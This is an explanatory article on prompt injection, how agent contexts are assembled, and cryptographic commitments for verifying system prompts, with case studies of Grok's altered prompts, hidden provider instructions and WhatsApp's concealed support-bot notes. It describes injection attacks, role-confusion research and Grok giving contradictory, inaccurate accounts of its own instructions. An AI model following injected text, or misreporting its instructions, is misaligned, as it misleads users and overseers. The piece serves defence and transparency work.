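# Prompt Injection, Hidden System Prompts and Verifiable Input Commitments in AI Agents

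## What an AI agent reads and who can change it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, sending an email or paying for a ticket, and other software carries them out. The model's context is all the text it receives before it writes its next output, including standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, documents the agent has fetched and notes from earlier sessions. The context is the model's only input, so anyone who can write or alter part of it has some influence over what the agent does.

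Several parties write parts of an agent's context, and most of them cannot see what the others wrote. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator is the company or person that deploys an agent built on the model. Intermediaries may carry requests between the two, and strangers write the web pages and files that the agent opens. Attackers have exploited this access, and so have companies that wanted to steer a model without telling its users. In response, researchers and companies have developed checks on the inputs, most of which use standard cryptography. How useful a check is depends on which text it covers and who could write that text.

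### From the user's screen to the model

Suppose a traveler types "book me a refundable flight to Lisbon on Friday" into a travel company's app. The company is the operator, and its server adds other text before sending the request to the model. It puts a system prompt first, which contains standing instructions that the user usually does not see, such as an instruction to ask before spending more than 400 euros. It also adds a description of each tool the model may use, such as one that searches for flights and one that books them. Finally, it includes the earlier messages of the conversation, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

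The request may then pass through an intermediary, such as a gateway that resells access to several companies' models. Encryption protects the connection from the operator to the gateway and the connection from the gateway to the provider separately. The gateway decrypts the request and could read or change it before encrypting it again for the provider.

The provider also adds text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers, when a request includes tools, Anthropic's software builds a new system prompt from its own wording, the tool definitions and the operator's prompt, which ends up in the middle. Anthropic publishes an outline of this system prompt, with placeholders for some parts. On models that let an operator force the use of a tool, the software also writes the opening of the model's reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's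 models should behave, gives OpenAI wider freedom. OpenAI may insert system messages, and developers may not know what these contain or even that they exist.

The model's first output in this example is a request to search for flights on Friday. The operator's software runs the search, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then output a request to open an airline's page of refund rules, and the software adds the text of that page to the context too. One sentence from the traveler can lead to half a dozen calls to the model, each with a longer context than the last.

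| Text in the context | Who writes it | Who else could change it on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own instructions | Provider | Provider's staff |
| System prompt | Operator | Operator's staff, intermediary, provider |
| Tool descriptions | Tool maker or operator | Operator, intermediary, provider |
| Earlier conversation | User and model | Operator (which stores it), intermediary, provider |
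| User's new message | User | Operator, intermediary, provider |
| Search results, web pages, files | Author of the page or file | Website's host, tool maker, operator, intermediary, provider |
| Saved notes ("memory") | Model, user or operator | Operator, intermediary, provider, and anyone whose text the model summarized into a note |

The traveler normally sees little beyond the conversation. The operator can in principle see everything except the provider's own instructions. The provider holds the complete context but cannot tell whether the text presented as the user's is what the user typed. OpenAI acknowledges that when a developer builds on its models, the model cannot determine whether a user separate from the developer even exists.

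### One sequence of tokens

Before the model receives all of these parts, software converts them into tokens, which are numbered fragments of text about the size of a short word, and joins them into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a software library that many developers use to run open models, explains that the model receives a sequence of tokens to continue, however an app displays the chat.

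Special marker tokens show where each message starts and which role it has: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the format guide for the company's gpt-oss models, contains a complete example. It starts with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning effort. In the developer message, the developer asks for a friendly tone and defines three functions for looking up locations and weather. Next come a question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's output. The example ends with a marker that opens the model's next message, which the model then writes. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, and OpenAI's products reserve the system message for OpenAI.

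These markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Hugging Face compares two models fine-tuned from the same base model that use different markers, and either would do far worse with the other's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the developer's prompt, the user's question and any retrieved content form one sequence, with no separate channel for instructions, and that the model processes every token in it with the same architectural privilege.

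Providers therefore train a ranking into the model. In OpenAI's version, messages from OpenAI outrank those from developers, which outrank those from users. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude acts on behalf of Anthropic, operators and users. Neither company includes web pages or files among the parties its models should obey.

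The ranking is coarser than an agent needs. A fare table from the airline's own database and a stranger's blog post both arrive as tool output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow a finer ranking spelled out in the text itself. Its 853 tasks contain contradictory instructions, each tagged with one of up to twelve ranks. Many concern routine matters such as code indentation, and none of the conflicts is an attack. The best models of spring 2026 passed about 40 percent of the tasks. A single unmet instruction failed a whole task, so the models may still have resolved most conflicts correctly. But accuracy fell as the number of ranks grew, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 it dropped by more than 8 percent when the researchers changed only the notation for rank.

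Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wanted to measure which speaker a model internally treats as the source of a passage. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because only the label varied, the classifier could not learn to rely on style. They then gave the models text written in the style of a user but labeled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifier put the probability of user text at 79 to 88 percent and the probability of tool output at 18 percent or less, so the style of the text had more influence than its label.

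The measurement also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2 percent where the classifier found the least confusion about who was speaking and 70 percent where it found the most. The correlation could have other causes, but Ye and colleagues could take the measurement before the model began generating its answer. So even when a web page is correctly labeled, the model may still treat a sentence on it as the user's.

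### The name "prompt injection"

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though it comes from a party without authority over the agent. The weakness became known in 2022 through GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The security company Preamble says it reported the problem privately to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The programmer Willison (2022) proposed the name that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the request to translate it. Willison later found that a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used the term on May 13.

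Both of them had SQL injection in mind. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a prepared string, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. Developers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, joining their own instructions to whatever the user had typed. Databases prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the program sends the command and the input separately and the database never interprets the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped language models could have a similar separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the then-current architecture.

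*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar cure. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and a parameterized query enforces the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Training the model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data as data, makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. David C recommends that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider may manipulate into misusing its privileges, and limit what it can do while it handles untrusted text. The results on role labels support this advice, since they locate the confusion inside the model, where no formatting could help.

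### Input integrity and four kinds of tampering

Input integrity means that the model received exactly the inputs the relevant parties believe it received. Whether it holds depends on which party's beliefs are considered. If the travel company quietly instructs its agent to favor a partner airline, input integrity holds for the company, which knows about the instruction, but not for the traveler, who thinks the agent has only the request and some neutral house rules.

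Breaches differ in who acts and whether that party was authorized to write in that part of the context. Parties often have access without authority. For example, a gateway can access every message it carries but has no authority over any of them.

Prompt substitution is the replacement of the system prompt or a user's message before it reaches the model. A gateway that changed "refundable" to "cheapest" would be doing this, as would an employee who edited a system prompt without permission, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025. The person responsible typically has the technical means to make the change but not the authority.

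With hidden additions, by contrast, the provider or operator is authorized to write where it does, but someone else with a stake in the outcome does not know about the addition. Many additions are routine and nobody minds them, such as the current date, but customers would want to know about an instruction to steer them toward a partner's fares. A rule against unauthorized changes would not catch that instruction, because the writer has authority.

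Editing the history changes the record of what the user or the model said earlier, and the model has no memory of its own to check it against. If someone adds a line in which the traveler agrees to a nonrefundable fare, the model will proceed as though the traveler had agreed. OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced, which has honest uses. Hugging Face, for example, recommends writing the start of the model's answer to get output in the right format. Other edits are routine maintenance, as when OpenAI cuts ChatGPT conversations that have grown too long for the model, though the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An operator therefore has a fair amount of authority over the history it submits, but someone who breaks into its database has none.

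The writer of a prompt injection is usually an outsider. Someone who publishes a web page has full authority over the page but none over the agents that visit it. When an agent fetches the page, the operator's software may pass the text to the model under the correct label, with nothing changed or added. Input integrity in the strict sense then holds, but the attack can still work. Users can also carry out prompt injection by writing a message that persuades the model to break a rule in the operator's prompt, as in Goodside's examples.

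### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Cryptography offers ways to detect that a text has changed. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives an unrelated one, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash.

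A signer makes a digital signature for a text with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text. Signing does not hide the text or stop the signer from signing a different one later.

A commitment fixes a text in advance. The author publishes a value now and discloses the text later, and a verifier, meaning whoever does the checking, can tell whether the disclosed text is the one the author started with. Suppose the travel company wants to keep its system prompt from competitors but be able to show, if a dispute arises, what the prompt was on March 1. The prompt, *p*, contains the sentence "Offer a discount of at most 15 percent." The company draws a random number *r* of 256 bits, joins it to the prompt and hashes the result:

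*c* = H(*r* ‖ *p*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The company publishes *c* on March 1 and keeps *r* and *p* secret. In June a customer complains that the agent refused a discount that other people got. The company opens the commitment by giving *r* and *p* to an auditor, who computes H(*r* ‖ *p*) and compares the result with the published *c*.

The company cannot feasibly pass off a different prompt, such as one with a limit of 5 percent, a property cryptographers call binding. It would need a prompt *p*′ and a number *r*′ such that H(*r*′ ‖ *p*′) also equals *c*. It may choose *r*′ freely and try as often as it likes, but it would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Even if the company plans the fraud before March 1 and prepares both versions together, the best general method takes about 2^128 hash computations, far more than all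 the world's computers could carry out. Because *r* always has the same length, the company also cannot shift the boundary and present the end of the random number as the start of the prompt.

The random number *r* provides the other property, hiding. If the company published H(*p*) without it, a competitor who had seen the wording leak and lacked only the current discount limit could write out the prompt with every whole percentage from 0 to 100, hash all 101 versions in well under a second, and find the one that matches. System prompts are often this guessable because much of their wording is boilerplate. With *r* included, the competitor would have to try 2^256 random numbers for each of the 101 versions. Using a fresh *r* for each publication also keeps outsiders from noticing whether the prompt has changed. Hiding needs a slightly different assumption from binding, namely that a hash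 of a partly random input reveals nothing useful about the rest of it. Cryptographers are comfortable making that assumption about SHA-256.

Binding applies only to the value *c*, so the company could still publish commitments to two different prompts on March 1 and open whichever suits it in June. To prevent this, everyone has to look for *c* in the same public place, with a date and preferably the company's signature.

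### Four claims about a text

Once the auditor has checked the commitment, it is tempting to conclude that the agent behaved as the prompt required. Several separate claims lie between the one and the other:

1. The operator committed to this text.
2. The model read this text.
3. The model read nothing else.
4. The text is harmless.

Given an agreed place and date of publication, the arithmetic above shows whether the operator committed to the text, but not whether the model read it. The operator could publish a commitment to one prompt and send the provider another. Evidence of what the model read has to come from where the model runs. It might be a signed statement from the provider, or an attestation, which is a signed statement (usually from hardware) of which program ran and on what data. It might also be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone did a computation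 correctly without revealing its private inputs.

It is harder to show that the model read nothing else, because evidence about one part of a sequence doesn't limit what the rest can contain. Suppose the travel company's prompt reaches the model intact, with a matching hash and a valid signature from the provider, but is followed by the line "favor our partner airline." Every check on the committed prompt still passes. To rule out the extra line, a check has to cover the entire sequence as it enters the model, on every call in the run. In later calls, that sequence includes the airline's refund page. The company could not have committed to that page on March 1, because nobody knew then which page the agent would open. The most anyone can do is record such text as it arrives.

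A provider may want to keep its instructions private and disclose only their hash, which makes verification harder. The verifier then learns that some fixed text was in that position, but cannot tell whether it was a date or an instruction to favor a partner airline.

A commitment cannot establish that a text is harmless. A hash function processes characters without regard to their meaning, so the hash of a page that hijacks agents is as valid as the hash of a timetable. An operator can make a valid commitment to a prompt that orders the agent to conceal cheaper fares. Opening the commitment lets people read and judge the text, but reading may not be enough, because the effect of a passage depends on the model and on everything else in the context. Ye and colleagues found that even the style of a sentence can change which source the model attributes it to. A commitment does give investigators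 a text that its author can no longer swap for a more innocent one.

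## Grok's altered system prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app and also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it in a post. xAI writes the system prompt behind every reply on X, so one edit can affect all of them. Three changes to Grok's prompts made news in 2025. xAI blamed the February and May changes on people acting without permission, and the July change on a faulty software update.

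### May 2025: replies about South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into answers on unrelated subjects. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another about a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the pattern first, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users objected that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologize and then bring up South Africa again. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

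xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15 it posted a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes at length. It attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on May 14. (California was on daylight time by then, so the hour is ambiguous.) The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Whoever made it had got around xAI's review process. xAI did not name the person or mention any consequences. Nor did it explain how someone could get such access or why nobody noticed at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out.

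Grok's replies about the cause were contradictory. When CNBC asked whether it had instructions to promote the idea, it answered no, but in other replies it claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real. The Decoder also reproduced a supposed copy of the altered prompt, shared by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. That text came from Grok too, and a language model can generate a convincing fake prompt as well as an accurate copy of its real one.

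Outsiders therefore established what Grok posted and roughly when it started and stopped, but the explanation comes only from xAI. It is plausible, because adding an instruction to a shared prompt would make Grok suddenly bring up the same topic across unrelated conversations, and deleting the instruction would end it. Retraining a model usually takes longer to do and undo. But Musk had repeatedly amplified the same claims about South Africa, and no public evidence shows whether the person acted alone.

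### February 2025: an instruction that users could read

Three months earlier, users had found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed it. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had not been involved. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

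The public had better evidence in this case than in May. xAI did not stop Grok from disclosing its prompt, so several people could read the instruction, and the company then acknowledged it. Babuschkin took the episode as proof that the system was working. But the public again had only xAI's word for who ordered the change.

The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer than they had originally been, even after the instruction was removed. In tests in April, Grok no longer named the two as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning (further training of the model) or some adjustment of its output. Random variation between answers could also explain part of the difference. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about controls other than the system prompt.

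### July 2025: instructions missing from the public files

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can see the dated history of each file. In early July, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users had read the instructions and complained of a turn to the right.

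By then the X bot was posting antisemitic messages, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler." US senators wrote in a letter to Musk that it had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, initially guessed that the two new instructions were responsible. xAI apparently suspected something similar, because on the night of July 8 it removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims, according to a Verge report cited by The Decoder.

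xAI later gave another cause, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it had updated some code that ran before the bot's own, and this code had added a set of obsolete instructions to what Grok received. The update was live for 16 hours. One of the old instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

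If xAI's explanation is right, Grok received instructions for 16 hours that had never been in the public files. Readers also cannot tell from those files whether the explanation is wrong and the cause lies elsewhere.

The prompt may not have been the whole cause. The software developer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the system prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk said in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." xAI, however, officially cleared the underlying model, and Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. The prompt and the training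 may both have contributed, with the obsolete instructions triggering behavior that the training had made unusually easy to trigger. Checks on the inputs could confirm or refute the role of the instructions, but would reveal nothing about the training.

### The insider and xAI's remedies

An insider is hard to defend against because they already have working credentials and often a legitimate reason to edit the prompt. Encrypting the connection between user and server doesn't help, because the edit happens on the provider's side. In February an xAI employee changed the prompt without asking, and in May someone got around the existing review process. xAI promised additional checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review.

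People can skip a review unless software enforces it. For example, the server could refuse to load any prompt that a second person has not approved. A server administrator might still be able to turn that rule off, and no review prevents a change that management wants. According to xAI, the harmful text in the July episode arrived through a code update, so a review limited to edits of the prompt file would have missed it.

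xAI also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. Users had been the first to notice the changes in both February and May, so such a team could plausibly have shortened either episode. But it can only react to answers that Grok has already given, and in July the faulty update still ran for 16 hours.

The third remedy, publishing the instructions, lets people read them, compare versions and object to a particular sentence. In mid-July, for instance, xAI acknowledged that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, and Willison could point his readers to the exact line and the date xAI published it.

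Nothing links the prompt file xAI publishes on GitHub to the text the model receives. Willison said xAI updates the repository manually, called that process "clearly not adequate for the job," and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic publication would keep xAI from forgetting to post updates, but it would have revealed the July instructions only if it copied the finished prompt, after all the code that adds to it had run. Even then, the public would have to trust xAI's software to copy the right text.

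Asking a model for its system prompt is an unreliable way to learn it. In July 2025 a subscriber reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this as a retreat from openness, then learned that it might be a display error. Another user did get a prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, but Willison noted that it might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

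The repository seems to have fallen out of regular use. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, still credited xAI with regular releases. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatically generated profile of the repository, listed the last change as six months old and the maintainers' responsiveness as "inactive." An April 2026 entry in Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* (2026) calls Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI. It is unclear whether xAI has resumed updates since then. The prompts may have hardly changed, but readers cannot tell from an old file whether it still matches the prompt in use.

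### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, with dated entries for later changes. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes them as the "core" prompts of the website and mobile apps, and says they do not apply when developers use Claude through its programming interface. The published prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic has updated it since early September 2026, when the older Fable 5.1 was current. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their leading models.

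The archive is useful to outsiders. In September 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and reported a long new section on copyright, which Anthropic had added within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it. The section contained a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample reply that declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude's reply matched the sample almost word for word. This is good evidence that the passage was in the prompt Claude received, though Claude could also have learned the example in training.

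He also found evidence of unpublished text. Fable 5's prompt had included a rule for ending abusive conversations. Fable 5.1's published prompt did not, but the model could still explain in detail when it might end a chat. According to its output, the rules came from separate blocks of text that Anthropic adds for each enabled feature, such as memory or web search. This account of the model's own context deserves some of the same caution as Grok's. But it is consistent with Anthropic's use of the word "core," and the Future of Life Institute cites an earlier finding by Willison that the published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools.

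Even the published part of the prompt differs from the text Claude receives. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's page contains a placeholder where the software inserts the current date, so a hash of the published file would never match a hash of the finished prompt, even if Anthropic published it honestly. To make the two comparable, Anthropic would have to commit to the fixed wording and the inserted values separately, or disclose the values so that a verifier could fill them in.

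### What governments ask vendors to disclose

US procurement policy treats a system prompt as possible evidence of a model's neutrality. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's executive order of July 23, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order requires the government's guidance to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation," so a vendor may offer evidence other than the prompt.

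Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to always request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to send feedback. An agency may also request items from a second list if its planned use calls for them. That list includes system prompts, including those that a reseller adds to someone else's model. An analysis in Lawfare criticizes the guidance for giving vendors flexibility over what they provide and letting them evaluate their own performance.

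A standard clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires the contractor to provide, if the government asks, "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behavior. A summary might be enough. The contractor must also give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation. System prompts are not on that list, although an official could argue that some prompt changes alter a safety policy.

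The European Union's code of practice for AI providers goes further on paper. Companies that sign it agree to include the system prompt itself in a report on each model, according to the text quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

None of these provisions requires a vendor to show that the disclosed prompt is the one in use. A company could submit an accurate prompt in January and run a different one in February. Advance notice would not have helped with the May 14 edit because, by xAI's account, the company did not know about it. The Energy Department's clause does require contractors to provide a way to log and audit interactions, and the log could include a commitment to the prompt used for each answer.

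### A commitment logged with each reply

In May 2025, X could have displayed a hash of the system prompt used for each of Grok's replies next to the reply. xAI said at the time that it did not protect its prompts, so it could have hashed the text without adding a random number. A new random number for each reply would have changed the hash every time, hiding any change to the prompt.

The value shown in replies would have changed when the prompt was edited. Anyone could have dated the edit to the gap between two consecutive replies, without relying on xAI's statement or working out which hour "3:15 AM PST" meant. According to The Decoder, xAI restored the previous version of the prompt. If so, the original value would have reappeared, and outsiders could have confirmed that the restoration was exact.

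On May 15, after the replies about South Africa had stopped, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. xAI left that question open, but the hash beside the answer might have settled it by showing whether Grok was still using the altered prompt. The hashes for the deleted replies would have survived only if a copy of the log existed elsewhere.

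A new value would not have revealed what the new prompt contained. xAI could have released the altered text for anyone to hash and compare. People could also have tested the version that Tufekci shared. A match would have confirmed that version, but a mismatch would not have shown that it was substantially wrong, since one misplaced comma changes the hash.

The log also would not have identified the person who made the edit, which requires records of who logged in and who approved what. It could not have shown that the edit was wrong either, because legitimate edits also change the hash, whether they correct a typo or, like xAI's authorized edit in July, delete the line about politically incorrect claims.

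The result also depends on which text the software hashes. In July, a hash of the file on GitHub would have stayed the same through all 16 hours of the faulty update. To detect the obsolete instructions, the software would have had to hash the finished prompt just before the model received it, and handle the parts that normally vary, such as the date, separately. xAI would also have been running that software, so an employee who could get around the review in May might have been able to make the log keep recording the old value. The log would therefore need protection from the same people as the prompt.

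## Instructions added out of users' sight

xAI said that someone changed Grok's prompt without permission in May 2025. But many hidden instructions break no rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and WhatsApp have each added text that they were entitled to add but that users or developers could not see. In these cases, people dispute whether those affected should know about the text.

### GPT-5 and the current date

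Developers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider. They might expect the model to receive only what they send. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API on August 15, 2025. He had not supplied the date, but GPT-5 answered correctly. A language model has no clock, and its training ends before its release, so the date must have come from text that OpenAI added. In a second request, Willison included his own system prompt, which asked for French. GPT-5 gave the same date in French, so his system prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

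Another user, Tommy Hughes, obtained what appeared to be the full text. It included the date and a number that set the default level of detail for answers, which developers could override. Willison could not confirm that the copy was genuine. But similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before, and when he asked GPT-5 about the setting, it gave the same number.

OpenAI's rules allow it to insert such messages, and these instructions look harmless. But if a developer compares the length of GPT-5's answers with another model's, part of the difference may come from OpenAI's default. The date also changes every day, so the same request sent on Monday and Tuesday gives the model different inputs. Willison asked for official documentation of everything that reaches the model.

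### Reminders in Claude conversations

Providers can also add text in the middle of a conversation. The system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 lists several reminders that Anthropic may send to Claude when a classifier flags a message or some other condition is met. They include an ethics reminder and a long-conversation reminder, and Anthropic adds the latter to the end of the user's own message. If a user's app hashed the message as typed, that hash would not match a hash of the message the model received.

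A user of Claude Opus 4.7 later posted about apparently triggering the ethics reminder. The user had sent a harmless greeting in an odd format, and Claude's visible reasoning mentioned that the reminder seemed to have triggered. When the user asked about it, Claude denied that the reminder existed, and later suggested that it had made the reminder up. The chat then ended, and the service answered the user's further attempts with an older model.

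The user ran no controlled comparison and thought the main alternative explanation was that the model had made up the reminder. Anthropic's list makes the report more believable but does not confirm it. If the prompt for Opus 4.7 contained the same list, Claude could have learned the name there without receiving the reminder. The switch to an older model is better evidence that some safeguard was active, because Anthropic's software, not the model, makes that switch.

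Reminders in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are easier to study because the program runs on the developer's own computer. *claude code system prompts*, a public repository maintained by the developer tools company Piebald, had listed about 40 of them by January 2026, and by April its record of changes covered 157 versions of the program. Piebald explains that Claude Code adds large portions of its system prompt depending on the user's settings and environment, and that its built-in agents have prompts of their own. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Willison noted in April 2026 that it automatically adds prompts at the end of a turn to keep the model working toward a goal.

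### WhatsApp's notes to its support chatbot

On October 8, 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages, discovered text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that browsers did not display. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help center and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them.

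One note concerned people who want to delete their WhatsApp account but have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app, so these people have to wait for it to remove the account automatically, which happens 30 days after deactivation or after 120 days without use (365 in the United States). The note repeated these periods and told the chatbot not to recommend "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another note applied when a user mentioned lawyers, lawsuits or courts. It told the chatbot not to cite privacy laws from then on, even if the user brought them up, and to refer the person to a lawyer.

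WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes were meant for the chatbot people reach by messaging WhatsApp Support, and that a bug had exposed them. The notes were therefore for the customer service bot, not the general Meta AI assistant. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages Telling Its AI Chatbot* (2026) adds that one block mentioned the support chatbot by name. Most of the 102 blocks were routine, and some worked in users' favor. One of these, for example, barred the chatbot from advising people to lie about how old they are. Redact found no such notes on 300 help pages for Facebook and Instagram.

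WhatsApp spokesperson Joshua Breckman said the company wanted its support bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice." Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, accepts that a support bot should not assess lawsuits but argues that mentioning a regulator is not legal advice. WhatsApp's European privacy policy states that users can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another authority. Breckman's explanation fits the note about lawyers better than the one about deletion, which applied to anyone who had lost a phone, even if they had not asked a legal question.

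Outsiders have good evidence of what the pages contained. The Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from October 9 includes the note, and its copy from October 18 does not. But Redact did not test the chatbot, so nobody outside the company knows whether it followed the instructions. The instructions may still be in use, because WhatsApp described their exposure as the bug it had fixed. If WhatsApp had logged a commitment to the full context of each support chat, a regulator could now demand the text behind a particular chat and check whether the note was in it.

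### How far hidden text can move answers

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, studied whether a fact about the user has more effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They tested six 2024 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 50 demographic groups. In either the system prompt or the user's message, they identified the user as a member of one group, then asked the model for a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups. A sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was.

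Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be the negativity of a description of group *j* written for a user from group *i*. The bias for group *j* is the gap between its most and least negative descriptions:

*B*(*j*) = max over *i* of *s*(*i*, *j*) − min over *i* of *s*(*i*, *j*)

Neumann and colleagues averaged this over all the described groups and subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335. It was 0.127 for GPT-4o and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who serve to maintain an unequal status quo, but it described them neutrally when the user's message contained the same fact.

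The two conditions differed in wording as well as position, however. The system prompt also asked the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity," and the user's message did not, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, two short sentences hidden from the user changed how the model portrayed other people. The effect also extended to decisions. In a test about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third candidates on its priority list when the system prompt, rather than the user's message, identified the user as Black.

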